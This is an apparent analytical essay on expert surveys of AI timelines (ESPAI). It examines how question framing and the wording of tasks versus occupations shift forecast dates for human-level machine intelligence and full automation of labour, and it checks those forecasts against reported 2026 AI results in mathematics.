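| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Most sceptical 15% of respondents | 10% or less | 4% or less |
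| Median respondent | 50% | 30% |
| Most optimistic 15% of respondents | 90% or more | 75% or more |

The sceptics' figure for fixed probabilities comes from the question about a 10% chance, where 15% of respondents answered 20 years or more. The optimists' figure comes from the question about a 90% chance, where 15% answered 15 years or less.

The gap in percentage points is largest in the middle, but odds are a better measure close to 0% and 100%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50% is odds of 1 and 30% is odds of 0.43. The median odds are therefore 2.3 times as high under fixed probabilities, compared with about 2.7 times at the sceptical end and 3 times at the optimistic end. The framing seems to shift people by a broadly similar amount whether they are sceptical or optimistic about HLMI, which is a problem for any explanation that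 applies only to some of them.

One such explanation is that low probabilities come easily when the questionnaire names a near year. A respondent who reads "10 years" may think of everything that machines still can't do and type 2%. Under fixed probabilities nobody can answer 2%, because the lowest probability on offer is 10%, and the respondent has to look for a year in which HLMI has a real chance. If this were the main cause, the gap would be widest for near years and would fade further out. For HLMI it grows instead, from 14 points at 10 years to 31 points at 40 years. The optimists' answers about occupations show the same thing even more clearly:

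| Chance of FAOL, most optimistic 15% | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10% or more | 10% or more |
| Within 20 years | 50% or more | 30% or more |
| Within 50 years | 90% or more | 60% or more |

The framings agree at 10 years, where this explanation predicts the biggest difference, and then move apart.

A second explanation is that people who doubt HLMI will ever arrive can express that doubt more easily under fixed years, where they can type 0% or 10% three times. Under fixed probabilities, they must name a year for a 90% chance unless they think to type "never" in a box that asks for a number. Very few did. Each "never" counts as 100,000,000 years, so the mean answer of 457,000 years for a 90% chance of HLMI corresponds to about four such answers among 875 people. Under fixed years, at least 15% of respondents gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less even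 within 40 years. Some of them would presumably have given a date if the survey had required one.

There is also a hint that people who can't name a date skip the question. Grace and colleagues report that respondents most often skipped the fixed-probabilities question about automating the job of AI researcher. Of those who saw it, 90.3% answered, compared with an average of 96% for each question. But skipping can't explain much of the gap for HLMI, because the fixed-probabilities group gave slightly more usable answers there than the fixed-years group.

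If doubt were the main cause, optimists would show little or no gap, but they show a large one. Doubt may still matter a great deal for distant dates, where its effect should be largest, but this is untested. ESPAI's fixed-years questions stop at 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, so there are no fixed-years answers to compare with a 90% date a century away.

The years on the questionnaire may also suggest a scale. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may read them as "soon", "later" and "much later", and answer with a low, a middling and a higher probability without thinking hard about the actual dates. If so, the answer for a given period should depend on which other periods are offered. Ten years should get a low probability when it is the shortest period offered and a high one when it is the longest.

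Answers to the laundry-folding question fit this explanation. The median probability given for ten years rose from 55% in 2016, when ten years was the nearest date offered, to 80% in 2019, when it was the furthest. Real progress between the surveys seems unlikely to explain the rise, because the fixed-probabilities answers moved towards later dates over the same period. The surveys also differed in other ways and the groups were small, so the evidence is suggestive at best. However, this is the only explanation here that accounts for the milestones on which the usual effect disappeared in 2019.

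Anyone with the raw data could also check this explanation by comparing survey waves. ESPAI asks about a set number of years from the survey date, so the calendar years move forward with each wave. If respondents react mainly to whether a date sounds soon or much later, their fixed-years answers should change less between waves than their fixed-probabilities answers. No one has published this comparison. A survey could also easily test the explanation directly by randomly giving some people 10, 20 and 40 years and others 20, 40 and 80. The fixed probabilities may influence answers too, because a respondent who sees 10%, 50% and 90% in a row could reasonably infer that the event's probability is supposed to reach all three.

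Round numbers clearly affect both framings. Of the nine percentiles that Adamczewski gives for HLMI under fixed probabilities, seven are round numbers such as 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100 years, and the other two are 7 and 15. Someone who thinks the 50% date is 30 years away might type 20 or 50. But rounding should push some answers up and others down, so it would produce a consistent gap between the framings only if people tended to round years down, which no one has tested.

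When asked for a probability, some people answer 50% to mean that they have no idea. This habit would raise the fixed-years answers for near years and lower them for far ones. It might therefore contribute to the gap at 40 years, where the median answer is exactly 50%. At 10 and 20 years, the gap exists even though this habit would narrow it.

Some of the remaining fixed-years respondents may have divided 100% among the three periods, as the people whose answers the team removed probably did. If a person typed 10%, 30% and 50% as the chances of arrival within each period, the chances of arrival by each date would be 10%, 40% and 90%. The median fixed-years answers for HLMI are also 10%, 30% and 50%, so if many respondents misread the question this way, correcting for it would remove most of the gap beyond 20 years.

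The team caught 67 people doing this according to one part of the paper's appendix, but 7 according to another. Anyone reusing the data should resolve this discrepancy. Either way, anyone who always split 100% into three rising numbers would have stayed in the data.

The answers about retail salespeople suggest that it wasn't common for respondents to misread the question and divide 100% among the years. At least half of the fixed-years respondents gave a 90% chance or more by 2073. Dividing up 100% would have left them at most 10% for 2043, but only about 15% of respondents gave so low a number for that year. So most of the people with high answers for 2073 must have understood the question. Respondents kept the same framing for the whole survey, so misreading is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap for HLMI, though it might add to it.

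### Experiments on how people state uncertainty

Decision analysts have directly compared the two framings on quantities whose true values they could check. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008), Abbas, Budescu and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly between betting on an uncertain quantity and betting on a wheel of fortune with a known chance of winning. In one method, the researchers fixed the wheel's chance of winning and varied the value of the quantity until the participant found the two bets equally attractive; in the other, they fixed the value and varied the chance.

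Fixed values produced slightly but consistently better results. Participants contradicted themselves less often and gave more accurate and more precise estimates. They were also a little faster, and most preferred this method.

This is the closest laboratory match to the ESPAI contrast, and it mildly favours fixed years. However, ESPAI respondents type three numbers into boxes, in a survey that takes about 16 minutes, rather than reaching them through a series of bets. A small accuracy advantage on ordinary quantities also gives no reason to expect one method to produce dates twice as far away as the other.

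Psychologists have found a much larger difference when they ask for ranges. When people give a range that they are 80% sure contains a country's population, for example, the true figure falls outside it far more often than 20% of the time. In *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) used the term "format dependence" for the general phenomenon that people with the same knowledge look overconfident or well calibrated depending on how the experimenter asks. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, then showed participants a range and asked how likely it was to contain the true value. The overconfidence almost vanished, even for the same ranges.

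Their explanation is that people think of a few similar cases and treat them as if they were the whole population. This does little harm when they judge a probability. If someone remembers four cases and one of them lies below a given value, then one quarter is a crude estimate of the share below that value, but on average it is right. The spread of the cases is misleading, though. For n cases drawn at random, the chance that a new case falls between the smallest and the largest is

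(n − 1) / (n + 1)

The span of four remembered cases has a 3/5, or 60%, chance of containing the right answer. A person who treats it as an 80% range will be wrong 40% of the time, twice as often as they expect.

The fixed-probabilities framing in ESPAI resembles the request for a range, because the 10% and 90% dates enclose 80% of the probability. A researcher who imagines four ways AI might develop, and uses the fastest and slowest for those dates, will put them too close together. The fixed-years framing resembles the request for a probability, so it should be less prone to this error.

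But too narrow a range would not produce the gap in the survey. It would make the 10% date too late and the 90% date too early, and leave the 50% date roughly unchanged. In the 2023 answers, fixed probabilities halved the number of years until both the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI, so the whole lower half of the curve moved earlier. Overconfidence about ranges may well affect ESPAI respondents too, but something else must be shifting their dates.

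Wording can also shift a forecast when the years stay the same. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked some people for their chances of living to a certain age or beyond, and others for their chances of dying by that age. The two chances should add up to 100%, so a person with a 75% chance of living to 80 has a 25% chance of dying before then. Across three studies with about 2,300 respondents, answers to the question about living implied a life expectancy 7 to 9 years longer than answers to the question about dying. The researchers linked the difference to the thoughts each wording brought to mind.

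That study shows how much a forecast of a date can depend on which outcome people are thinking about, since they expected death sooner when the question was about death. Both versions used fixed ages, so the study didn't compare fixed years with fixed probabilities. Something similar might still happen in ESPAI. Asking when HLMI will reach a 90% chance invites respondents to picture its arrival, while asking about the next ten years may bring the obstacles to mind. A survey could test this by asking some respondents for the chance that HLMI will still not exist in 2043, which no ESPAI wave has done.

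Showing respondents example probabilities can matter even more. In a study cited by Grace and colleagues, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. People who first saw example odds for unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. Most of them also give HLMI within 20 years more than a tiny probability, which leaves less room for an effect of that size.

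Participants in all these experiments knew that a true value existed, since a country has a population and everyone dies at some age. They could also draw on many similar cases. A researcher forecasting HLMI, by contrast, has no earlier arrivals to remember and may believe there will never be one. The laboratory results make it plausible that framing changes answers by a large amount, but they don't establish which of ESPAI's framings is closer to what researchers believe, or to what will happen.

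### Checking the forecasts against events

HLMI has not arrived yet, but some of the narrower milestones have, and the most striking are in mathematics. The 2023 aggregate forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, within 27 years (by about 2050). It gave the same chance of AI routinely producing theorems for top journals within 22 years (by about 2045).

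In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, by working with the company's AI model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

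That was just over three years after the survey. It is less clear whether the Riemann proof meets the milestone, because the survey required AI to solve a problem "without more input from humans". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Taken literally, the milestone excludes a proof found this way.

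However, respondents were forecasting when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The proof therefore doesn't have to meet the condition itself if it shows that a lab could soon meet it. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. Together, these results make it very likely that the milestone has arrived or is close, more than twenty years ahead of the forecast.

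The theorem milestone is harder to judge. It requires AI to routinely and autonomously both come up with theorems and prove them. Solving famous problems that humans posed is impressive evidence of ability, but not quite the same task.

Researchers still had not foreseen this a year after the 2023 survey. Todd reports that in ESPAI's December 2024 wave, the estimate for an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054.

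The 2023 forecast for HLMI reached 10% in 2027, and the forecast for the mathematical problem reached 50% about three years after the HLMI forecast did. If the two curves had similar shapes, researchers as a group gave a solution by late 2026 a slightly less than 10% chance. A miss of that size is surprising, but a good forecaster who makes many forecasts will have a few.

No one has published the mathematics forecasts separately for the two framings, but the 2016 answers that Zhang and colleagues published are a partial substitute. The 50% date for a good high-school history essay was 2023 under fixed probabilities and 2036 under fixed years. Chatbots were writing such essays by about 2023. The dates for matching the best entrants in the Putnam contest were 2051 under fixed probabilities and 2066 under fixed years. Putnam problems have known solutions, and AI was already solving problems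 that had no known solution in 2026, so both dates were far too late and the fixed-years date was further off.

These two milestones happened to arrive early, but when Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks that appeared in 2016 and again in the later waves, they found that forecasts for 15 of them had moved to later dates. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 evidently thought the 2016 respondents had expected many tasks too soon. If they were right, the framing that produces later dates would have done better on those tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the team kept asking about every 2016 task, including some that AI may already have mastered, and respondents still had to give a future date or a probability.

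Questions with fixed dates have also produced much higher estimates for mathematics than ESPAI's combined forecast did. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a forecast of 81% from the most optimistic quarter of the experts and 30% from the most sceptical quarter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions only "solving" a problem, but the question also counted substantial help, and the Riemann proof clearly meets that condition. Counting help made the event easier to reach than ESPAI's milestone. Because the panel was also different and the survey later, the higher numbers can't be evidence about framing.

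Some forecasts proved too slow within weeks. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the same panel predicted the longest task, measured by the time it takes a person, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

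Todd reviewed a wider set of forecasts over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts mostly underestimated the pace of progress, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it even more. Leaders of AI companies, however, were slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by this point.

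### Why fast progress favours the earlier dates

If AI progresses faster than nearly everyone expected, whichever framing gives earlier dates will look better. A standard way to score forecasts makes the problem visible. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't:

(p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. On the Millennium question, an expert who forecast 81% gets (0.81 − 1)² ≈ 0.04, and one who forecast 30% gets 0.49.

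Suppose that two groups forecast a single milestone, and that their probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years match the typical answers about HLMI: 24%, 50% and 81% in the fixed-probabilities group, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the fixed-years group. The table shows each group's average score over the three dates, depending on when the milestone arrives:

| Arrival | Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group |
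|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| After 15 years | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| After 30 years | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| After more than 40 years | 0.32 | 0.12 |

In the first row, the milestone has arrived by all three dates, so the fixed-probabilities group scores (0.76² + 0.50² + 0.19²) / 3 = 0.29. This group's forecasts are much better than the other group's if the milestone comes soon, but much worse if it takes more than 40 years.

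Now suppose the fixed-years group is exactly right, so milestones of this kind arrive within 10 years 10% of the time, within 20 years 30% of the time and within 40 years 50% of the time. Over many independent milestones, it will have the better average score, 0.18 against 0.24. But on any single milestone, the fixed-probabilities group will win clearly 30% of the time and narrowly another 20% of the time. One early arrival therefore wouldn't show that fixed probabilities is the better method.

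The recent early arrivals are not independent. The results on the Navier–Stokes equations, the Riemann hypothesis and hundreds of smaller problems all came within a few months from the same generation of AI models. A forecaster who underestimated those models would have forecast all of these results too late. For comparing framings, they are therefore closer to one observation than to several hundred.

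A list of AI's famous successes compiled in 2026 is also a biased test, because it contains only milestones reached by then, and the earlier forecast will nearly always be closer on those. A fair comparison has to include milestones that AI has not reached, such as any unmet robotics tasks in ESPAI, and score each framing's probabilities for the same dates.

The 2023 data would support such a comparison. The survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 answers per task, or roughly 125 in each framing. An analyst could first score the two framings unadjusted, then stretch the fixed-probabilities dates by a constant factor until their average matches that of the fixed-years dates. The second comparison removes the advantage that fast progress gives to early dates. It would test whether one framing better predicts the order in which tasks will be achieved and better indicates how much confidence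 each forecast deserves.

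## Comparing forecasts for all tasks with forecasts for all occupations

In 2023, respondents who received fixed years put HLMI twice as far away as those who received fixed probabilities. The change from tasks to occupations had a larger effect, nearly quadrupling the wait in the combined forecast. The earlier waves show a gap in the same direction:

| Wave | HLMI answers | HLMI, 10% date | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL answers | FAOL, 10% date | FAOL, 50% date |
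|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 97 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

Sources differ slightly on the 2016 survey's date for FAOL. The paper on that wave by Grace and colleagues gives 122 years in the text, or 2138, but 120 years in the abstract, or 2136. The later paper by Grace and colleagues also contains both dates. The table uses 2138 because 120 looks like 122 rounded.

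AI Impacts first reported the 2022 results only for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It cautioned that the HLMI date was probably too early to summarize the whole survey, since respondents in 2016 had put full automation of labor (FAOL) much later. The 2022 date for FAOL came out only with the 2023 results. The announcement of the 2024 results gives neither date.

### The gap in years and as a ratio

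Subtracting the survey year from each date gives the wait that respondents expected. (For HLMI in 2022 this gives 38 years, one more than the published 37, because of rounding and later changes to the data cleaning.)

| Wave | Chance | Years to HLMI | Years to FAOL | Gap in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10% | 9 | 20 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | 10% | 7 | 28 | 21 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 10% | 4 | 14 | 10 | 3.5 |
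| 2016 | 50% | 45 | 122 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 50% | 38 | 142 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 50% | 24 | 93 | 69 | 3.9 |

The gap in years is five to seven times smaller at the 10% point than at the 50% point, but the ratio of the waits is nearly the same at both. The 10% waits are also so short that rounding affects the ratio. If the true wait for HLMI in 2023 were 4.4 years instead of 4, the ratio would be 3.2 instead of 3.5.

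So the lower half of the FAOL curve looks much like the HLMI curve with its time axis stretched. Under a constant stretch,

gap in years = (ratio − 1) × years to HLMI

and the gap is small at 10% simply because the 10% date for HLMI is close. The 20% dates from Adamczewski's rerun fit this pattern, at 8 years for HLMI and 28 for FAOL, a ratio of 3.5. The pattern breaks down at 80%, where the most sceptical respondents hold back the FAOL average for centuries.

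The formula also explains why the gap shrank from 104 to 69 years between 2022 and 2023. Both waits fell by just over a third, so the ratio stayed almost the same. If the wait for HLMI fell to 10 years and the ratio stayed at 3.9, the gap would be only 29 years, even though the wording would matter as much as before. Comparing a new wave with the old ones therefore requires ratios as well as years.

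### The gap in the unprocessed answers

These dates come from fitted and averaged curves, but the gap is just as clear in the median answers, which AI Impacts published for 2016 and Adamczewski for 2023:

| | HLMI, 2016 | FAOL, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
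| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | Not asked | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 3% | Not asked | 10% |

(The 2016 paper has 100 years instead of 90 for an even chance of FAOL. The difference doesn't affect the comparison.)

Among respondents who gave probabilities in 2023, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Respondents also gave FAOL a far lower probability at the longest time horizon, even though that horizon was ten years longer for FAOL than for HLMI.

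AI Impacts pointed out that the 2016 probabilities for 20 years differed by a factor of a thousand. In 2023 the factor was 15. These factors are a poor measure of the gap because they depend on how people write very small probabilities. Only about 50 people gave probabilities for FAOL in 2016, and most of their answers for 20 years were close to zero. If the median respondent had typed 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the factor would have been a hundred.

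The 2023 gap runs through the whole range of opinion. Under fixed probabilities, the answers for a 50% chance were:

| | Years to HLMI | Years to FAOL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic 15% | 7 or less | 20 or less | 2.9 |
| Median respondent | 20 | 70 | 3.5 |
| Most sceptical 15% | 50 or more | 200 or more | 4.0 |

The median FAOL forecast is later than at least 85% of respondents' HLMI forecasts. A few respondents with extreme views about jobs could not have produced this gap.

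The difference is also far too large to be due to chance. In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave an average probability of 34.7% to HLMI within 20 years and 12.3% to FAOL, a difference of 22.4 percentage points. With 837 people in the HLMI group and roughly 390 in the FAOL group, the standard error of that difference is at most about 3.1 points, so the difference is more than seven times its standard error.

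The median respondent put a 10% chance of FAOL 35 years later than a 10% chance of HLMI in both 2016 and 2023, whereas the combined dates for a 10% chance are only about ten years apart. Optimists account for the difference. In 2023, 15% of the fixed-years group gave FAOL at least a 30% chance within 20 years, which helped to raise the average to 12.3%, while the median was 2%. The combined forecast therefore reaches 10% in 2037, but the typical respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing didn't expect a 10% chance until about 2063.

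The medians also show how the two wording effects combine. These are the 2023 answers for the chance within 20 years:

| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | Below 10% | 2% |

The figure for FAOL under fixed probabilities is below 10% because the median respondent didn't expect the chance to reach 10% until 40 years had passed. Changing the milestone lowers the answer much more than changing the framing does, and changing both lowers it most.

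### Forecasts beyond the last year in the question

The average fixed-years answer for FAOL was only 24.7% at 50 years, the last period in the question, so the average curve has to roughly double beyond that point to reach 50%. For HLMI, the average answer was already 54.6% at 40 years. The 50% date for HLMI therefore falls between years that respondents were asked about, while the FAOL date depends on a guess about how their curves continue after 50 years.

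A hypothetical respondent who gives the median answers for FAOL (0%, 2% and 10%) shows how much room there is for guessing. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 94 years fits these answers well:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/94) × e^(−t/94)

Two other standard curves, the Weibull and the lognormal, fit them about equally well:

| Curve | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 93 years | Years until a 50% chance |
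|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 28% | 142 |
| Gamma | 0.5% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 26% | 158 |
| Lognormal | 0.4% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 22% | 229 |

The three curves are nearly identical over the period the question covers, but their 50% dates range from 2165 to 2252. The respondent might also think there is a 60% chance that some occupations will never be automatable. That view implies a curve that levels off at 40%, which can fit the same three answers but never reaches 50%. Gamma curves always rise to 100%, so a forecast that combines them will still have a 50% date, even if many respondents doubt that FAOL will ever arrive.

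The choice of curve affects the combined date less than it affects this one person's date. The average reaches 50% after 93 years, when the three curves differ by only about six points. Half of the sample also gave years directly, so their answers needed little extrapolation. This helps explain why Adamczewski found that other families of curves barely changed the results.

But no standard curve solves the problem of respondents who gave 0% for all three years. They made up at least about 7.5% of everyone who forecast FAOL, and their answers fit equally well with near certainty by 2116 and with almost no chance by then. Moving all of them from one extreme to the other would change the average for 2116 by 7.5 points. The FAOL curve rises by about half a point per year between its 10% and 50% dates, so the change would move the 50% date by around 15 years.

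Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing named their own 50% dates, but their answers still vary widely. The 85th percentile is ten times the 15th, compared with about seven times for HLMI.

### Movement between waves

The 50% date for FAOL moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Over the same periods, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, then 13 years earlier. The FAOL date changed more, partly because its samples were smaller and partly because its curve rises so slowly that a small change in the average probability moves the date by many years.

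Grace and colleagues chart a confidence interval around each curve but give none for the 50% date, so a reader has to estimate it. The standard error of an average of n probabilities is at most about 50/√n percentage points. For the 774 FAOL answers in 2023 that is 1.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of 3.5 points either way. The curve takes 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, or about two years per point, so the margin on the date is about seven years. The same calculation for the other forecasts gives:

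| Wave | Margin on the HLMI 50% date | Margin on the FAOL 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ±5 years | ±25 years |
| 2022 | ±4 years | ±20 years |
| 2023 | ±1 year | ±7 years |

These margins are rough. Using the maximum standard error makes them too wide, but the curves probably rise more slowly near 50% than they do on average before it, which makes them too narrow. The margins also leave out the uncertainty from extrapolation.

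Margins of error help to separate real changes from noise. The forecast date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, but the margin on that difference is about 32 years. The shift could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that researchers became more sceptical about automating jobs. Between 2022 and 2023 the date changed by 48 years, well above the margin of about 21 years, so expectations probably did move earlier.

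Grace and colleagues tested that last change among respondents who received fixed probabilities. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after dropping the most extreme answers at both ends. The forecast time until a 50% chance of FAOL fell by 37.5 years, with a 95% interval from 13 to 62. For HLMI it fell by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4. Both forecasts moved earlier, but the size of the change is much less certain for FAOL.

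Small differences in data processing also affect the FAOL forecast more than the HLMI forecast. Adamczewski's rerun of the published method matched the published 50% date for HLMI but missed the one for FAOL by six years. Each point in the average shifts the FAOL date by two years, so a three-point difference would be enough to explain the gap.

### What has replicated

Respondents put FAOL later than HLMI in all three waves with published dates, and under both framings in the two waves with published medians. The 2016 results by region, in the paper by Grace and colleagues, show the same pattern in two groups that disagreed widely about HLMI. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years and FAOL within 104 years. For those from North America, the figures were 74 and 169 years. Each regional figure for FAOL comes from a subset of 97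 respondents, so the exact sizes of these gaps mean little.

The wait for a 50% chance of FAOL has also stayed between two and four times the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI in the combined forecasts, in the median answers and in both of these regions. The ratio in the combined forecasts rose from 2.7 in 2016 to 3.7 in 2022, but the 2016 sample is too small to establish a trend.

The gap between the two combined forecasts has varied across surveys, from 77 years to 104 and then 69. All three gaps exceed sixty years, but that threshold is arbitrary, and a later survey could find a smaller gap just because researchers expect both milestones sooner. The FAOL date is even less reliable than the gap. The 2023 data suggest that researchers asked about all occupations typically put a 50% chance of full automation many decades away, but the data aren't precise enough to favor 2116 over 2100 or 2130.

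## Testing explanations for the later occupation dates

If every occupation is either one complicated task or a set of simpler ones, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. In that case, full automation of labor (FAOL) can't arrive after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

When one event guarantees another, the second is at least as probable as the first. So for any year t,

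P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

Jeffrey Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys but was not closely involved in them, reports that Katja Grace originally meant "task" to be general enough to include any occupation. Under that definition, HLMI is the harder milestone because it also covers tasks that nobody does for a living.

In the fixed-years framing in 2023, however, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years and FAOL only 12.3%. HLMI is reached by definition when machines can do every task, so the premise that someone can deny is the one about occupations. To deny it, they would have to believe that part of a job can remain even when machines can do all the tasks.

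The averages show how firmly they would have to believe it. The chance that both milestones arrive by 2043 can't be higher than the chance of FAOL alone, so

P(FAOL by 2043, given HLMI by 2043) ≤ 12.3% / 34.7% ≈ 35%

Someone who held both average forecasts would therefore think that, if machines can do every task by 2043, there is at least a 65% chance that there will still be some occupation they can't do.

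A later date for occupations than for HLMI is easier to believe if a job is a bundle of tasks. Machines might do each part of a head nurse's work better than she does, while no machine can decide which part matters most at a given moment. But deciding what to do next could also count as a task, and HLMI covers every task, so the disagreement is about what respondents count as a task.

Other explanations suppose that the two groups were, in effect, answering questions about different things. In the January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they list several possibilities. Two of these came from testing the questions. People may include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, and they may take FAOL to require adoption. In the October 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues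 still do not know the cause, and they no longer mention those two possibilities. Heninger finds none of the explanations completely satisfactory and thinks several may contribute. His best guess is that the gap has to do with what people imagine a task to be.

### The assumption that science continues

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." Someone who expects a war or a collapse could therefore forecast HLMI by 2047 under that assumption but give a much later date for FAOL.

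If this were the whole explanation, the expected disruption would have to be enormous. Let d be the chance of a disruption by 2043 that is bad enough to prevent FAOL. If HLMI and FAOL otherwise arrive together, then

P(FAOL by 2043) = (1 − d) × P(HLMI by 2043, given no disruption)

With the average answers, 1 − d is about 35%, so d is about 65%. If some disruptions only slowed science down, the total probability of disruption would have to be higher than 65%.

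Heninger doubts that researchers expect anything like this. Catastrophic climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic much worse than COVID are not very likely on such a short timescale, and COVID did not set AI back by decades. He also considers whether respondents expected activists to halt AI development, but the gap already existed in 2016, before the campaign group PauseAI was founded. AI itself could be the disruption, but respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 14.4% that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years.

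The rest of the questionnaire also counts against this explanation. The questions about single occupations don't include the assumption either, yet the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave machines a 90% chance of mastering retail sales by 2073. That forecast is hard to reconcile with a 65% chance that science breaks down by 2043. People who forecast FAOL also never saw the sentence about disruption, so they would have had to think of the possibility themselves.

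### Forecasts for single occupations

Before they reach FAOL, respondents forecast when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Grace and colleagues chart the combined 50% dates for these jobs alongside those for narrower tasks. They don't print the dates for the jobs, but the order of the chart places them among milestones whose dates they do give:

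| Milestone in the 2023 survey | Type | Years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | Occupation | About 12 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | Task | 12 |
| Install the wiring in a new home | Task | 17 |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | Task | 19 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | Task | 22 |
| HLMI | All tasks | 24 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | Task | 27 |
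| Surgeon | Occupation | More than 27 |
| AI researcher | Occupation | Later than surgeon |
| FAOL | All occupations | 93 |

Retail salesperson comes slightly before truck driver. So two of the four occupations arrive well before HLMI, and the other two arrive after it.

The late dates for surgeons and AI researchers are puzzling for the same reason as the late date for FAOL. A machine that can do every task human workers do should be able to operate on patients and do AI research, yet researchers predicted later dates for each of these jobs than for all tasks together. Since part of the gap appears even when the question is about a single job, neither the phrase "full automation of labor" nor the idea of replacing every worker at once can fully explain it.

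If the word "occupation" alone made respondents cautious, they should also have given late dates for drivers and salespeople, but they expected that both jobs could be automated within about 12 years.

### Leaving out physical work

People might think of tasks as mental work, such as translating a text or proving a theorem, and of occupations as including manual work. HLMI would then require only intelligence, while FAOL would also require very good robots. Heninger points out that for this to explain the later dates, researchers would have to expect more than 50 years of AI-assisted robotics research before machines could match the human hand.

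The respondents' other forecasts don't support that. Respondents gave robots an even chance of folding laundry and assembling LEGO within ten years, and of wiring a new home within 17. The wiring task is especially relevant because the robot must work in an unfamiliar building without further human help, and its forecast date is still seven years earlier than the one for HLMI.

This explanation also predicts that the last jobs to go will be manual. But respondents put AI researchers, who work almost entirely with their minds, later than surgeons. The survey also asked them to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers using O*NET, a database of occupations, and report the five most common groups:

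| Occupational group | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

More than half of these 312 answers are in computing, mathematics or science. Construction, repair and cleaning don't appear among the five groups. But many healthcare jobs involve skilled manual work, so physical work may account for some of the answers.

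Respondents had just seen "surgeon" and "AI researcher" in the list of four jobs, which may have prompted them to name other medical and computing jobs. But the list also included truck drivers, and transport jobs did not fill the top groups. Some respondents may well have left physical work out of HLMI, but this can't explain why they expected mental jobs to be among the last to be automated.

### Reading automation as adoption

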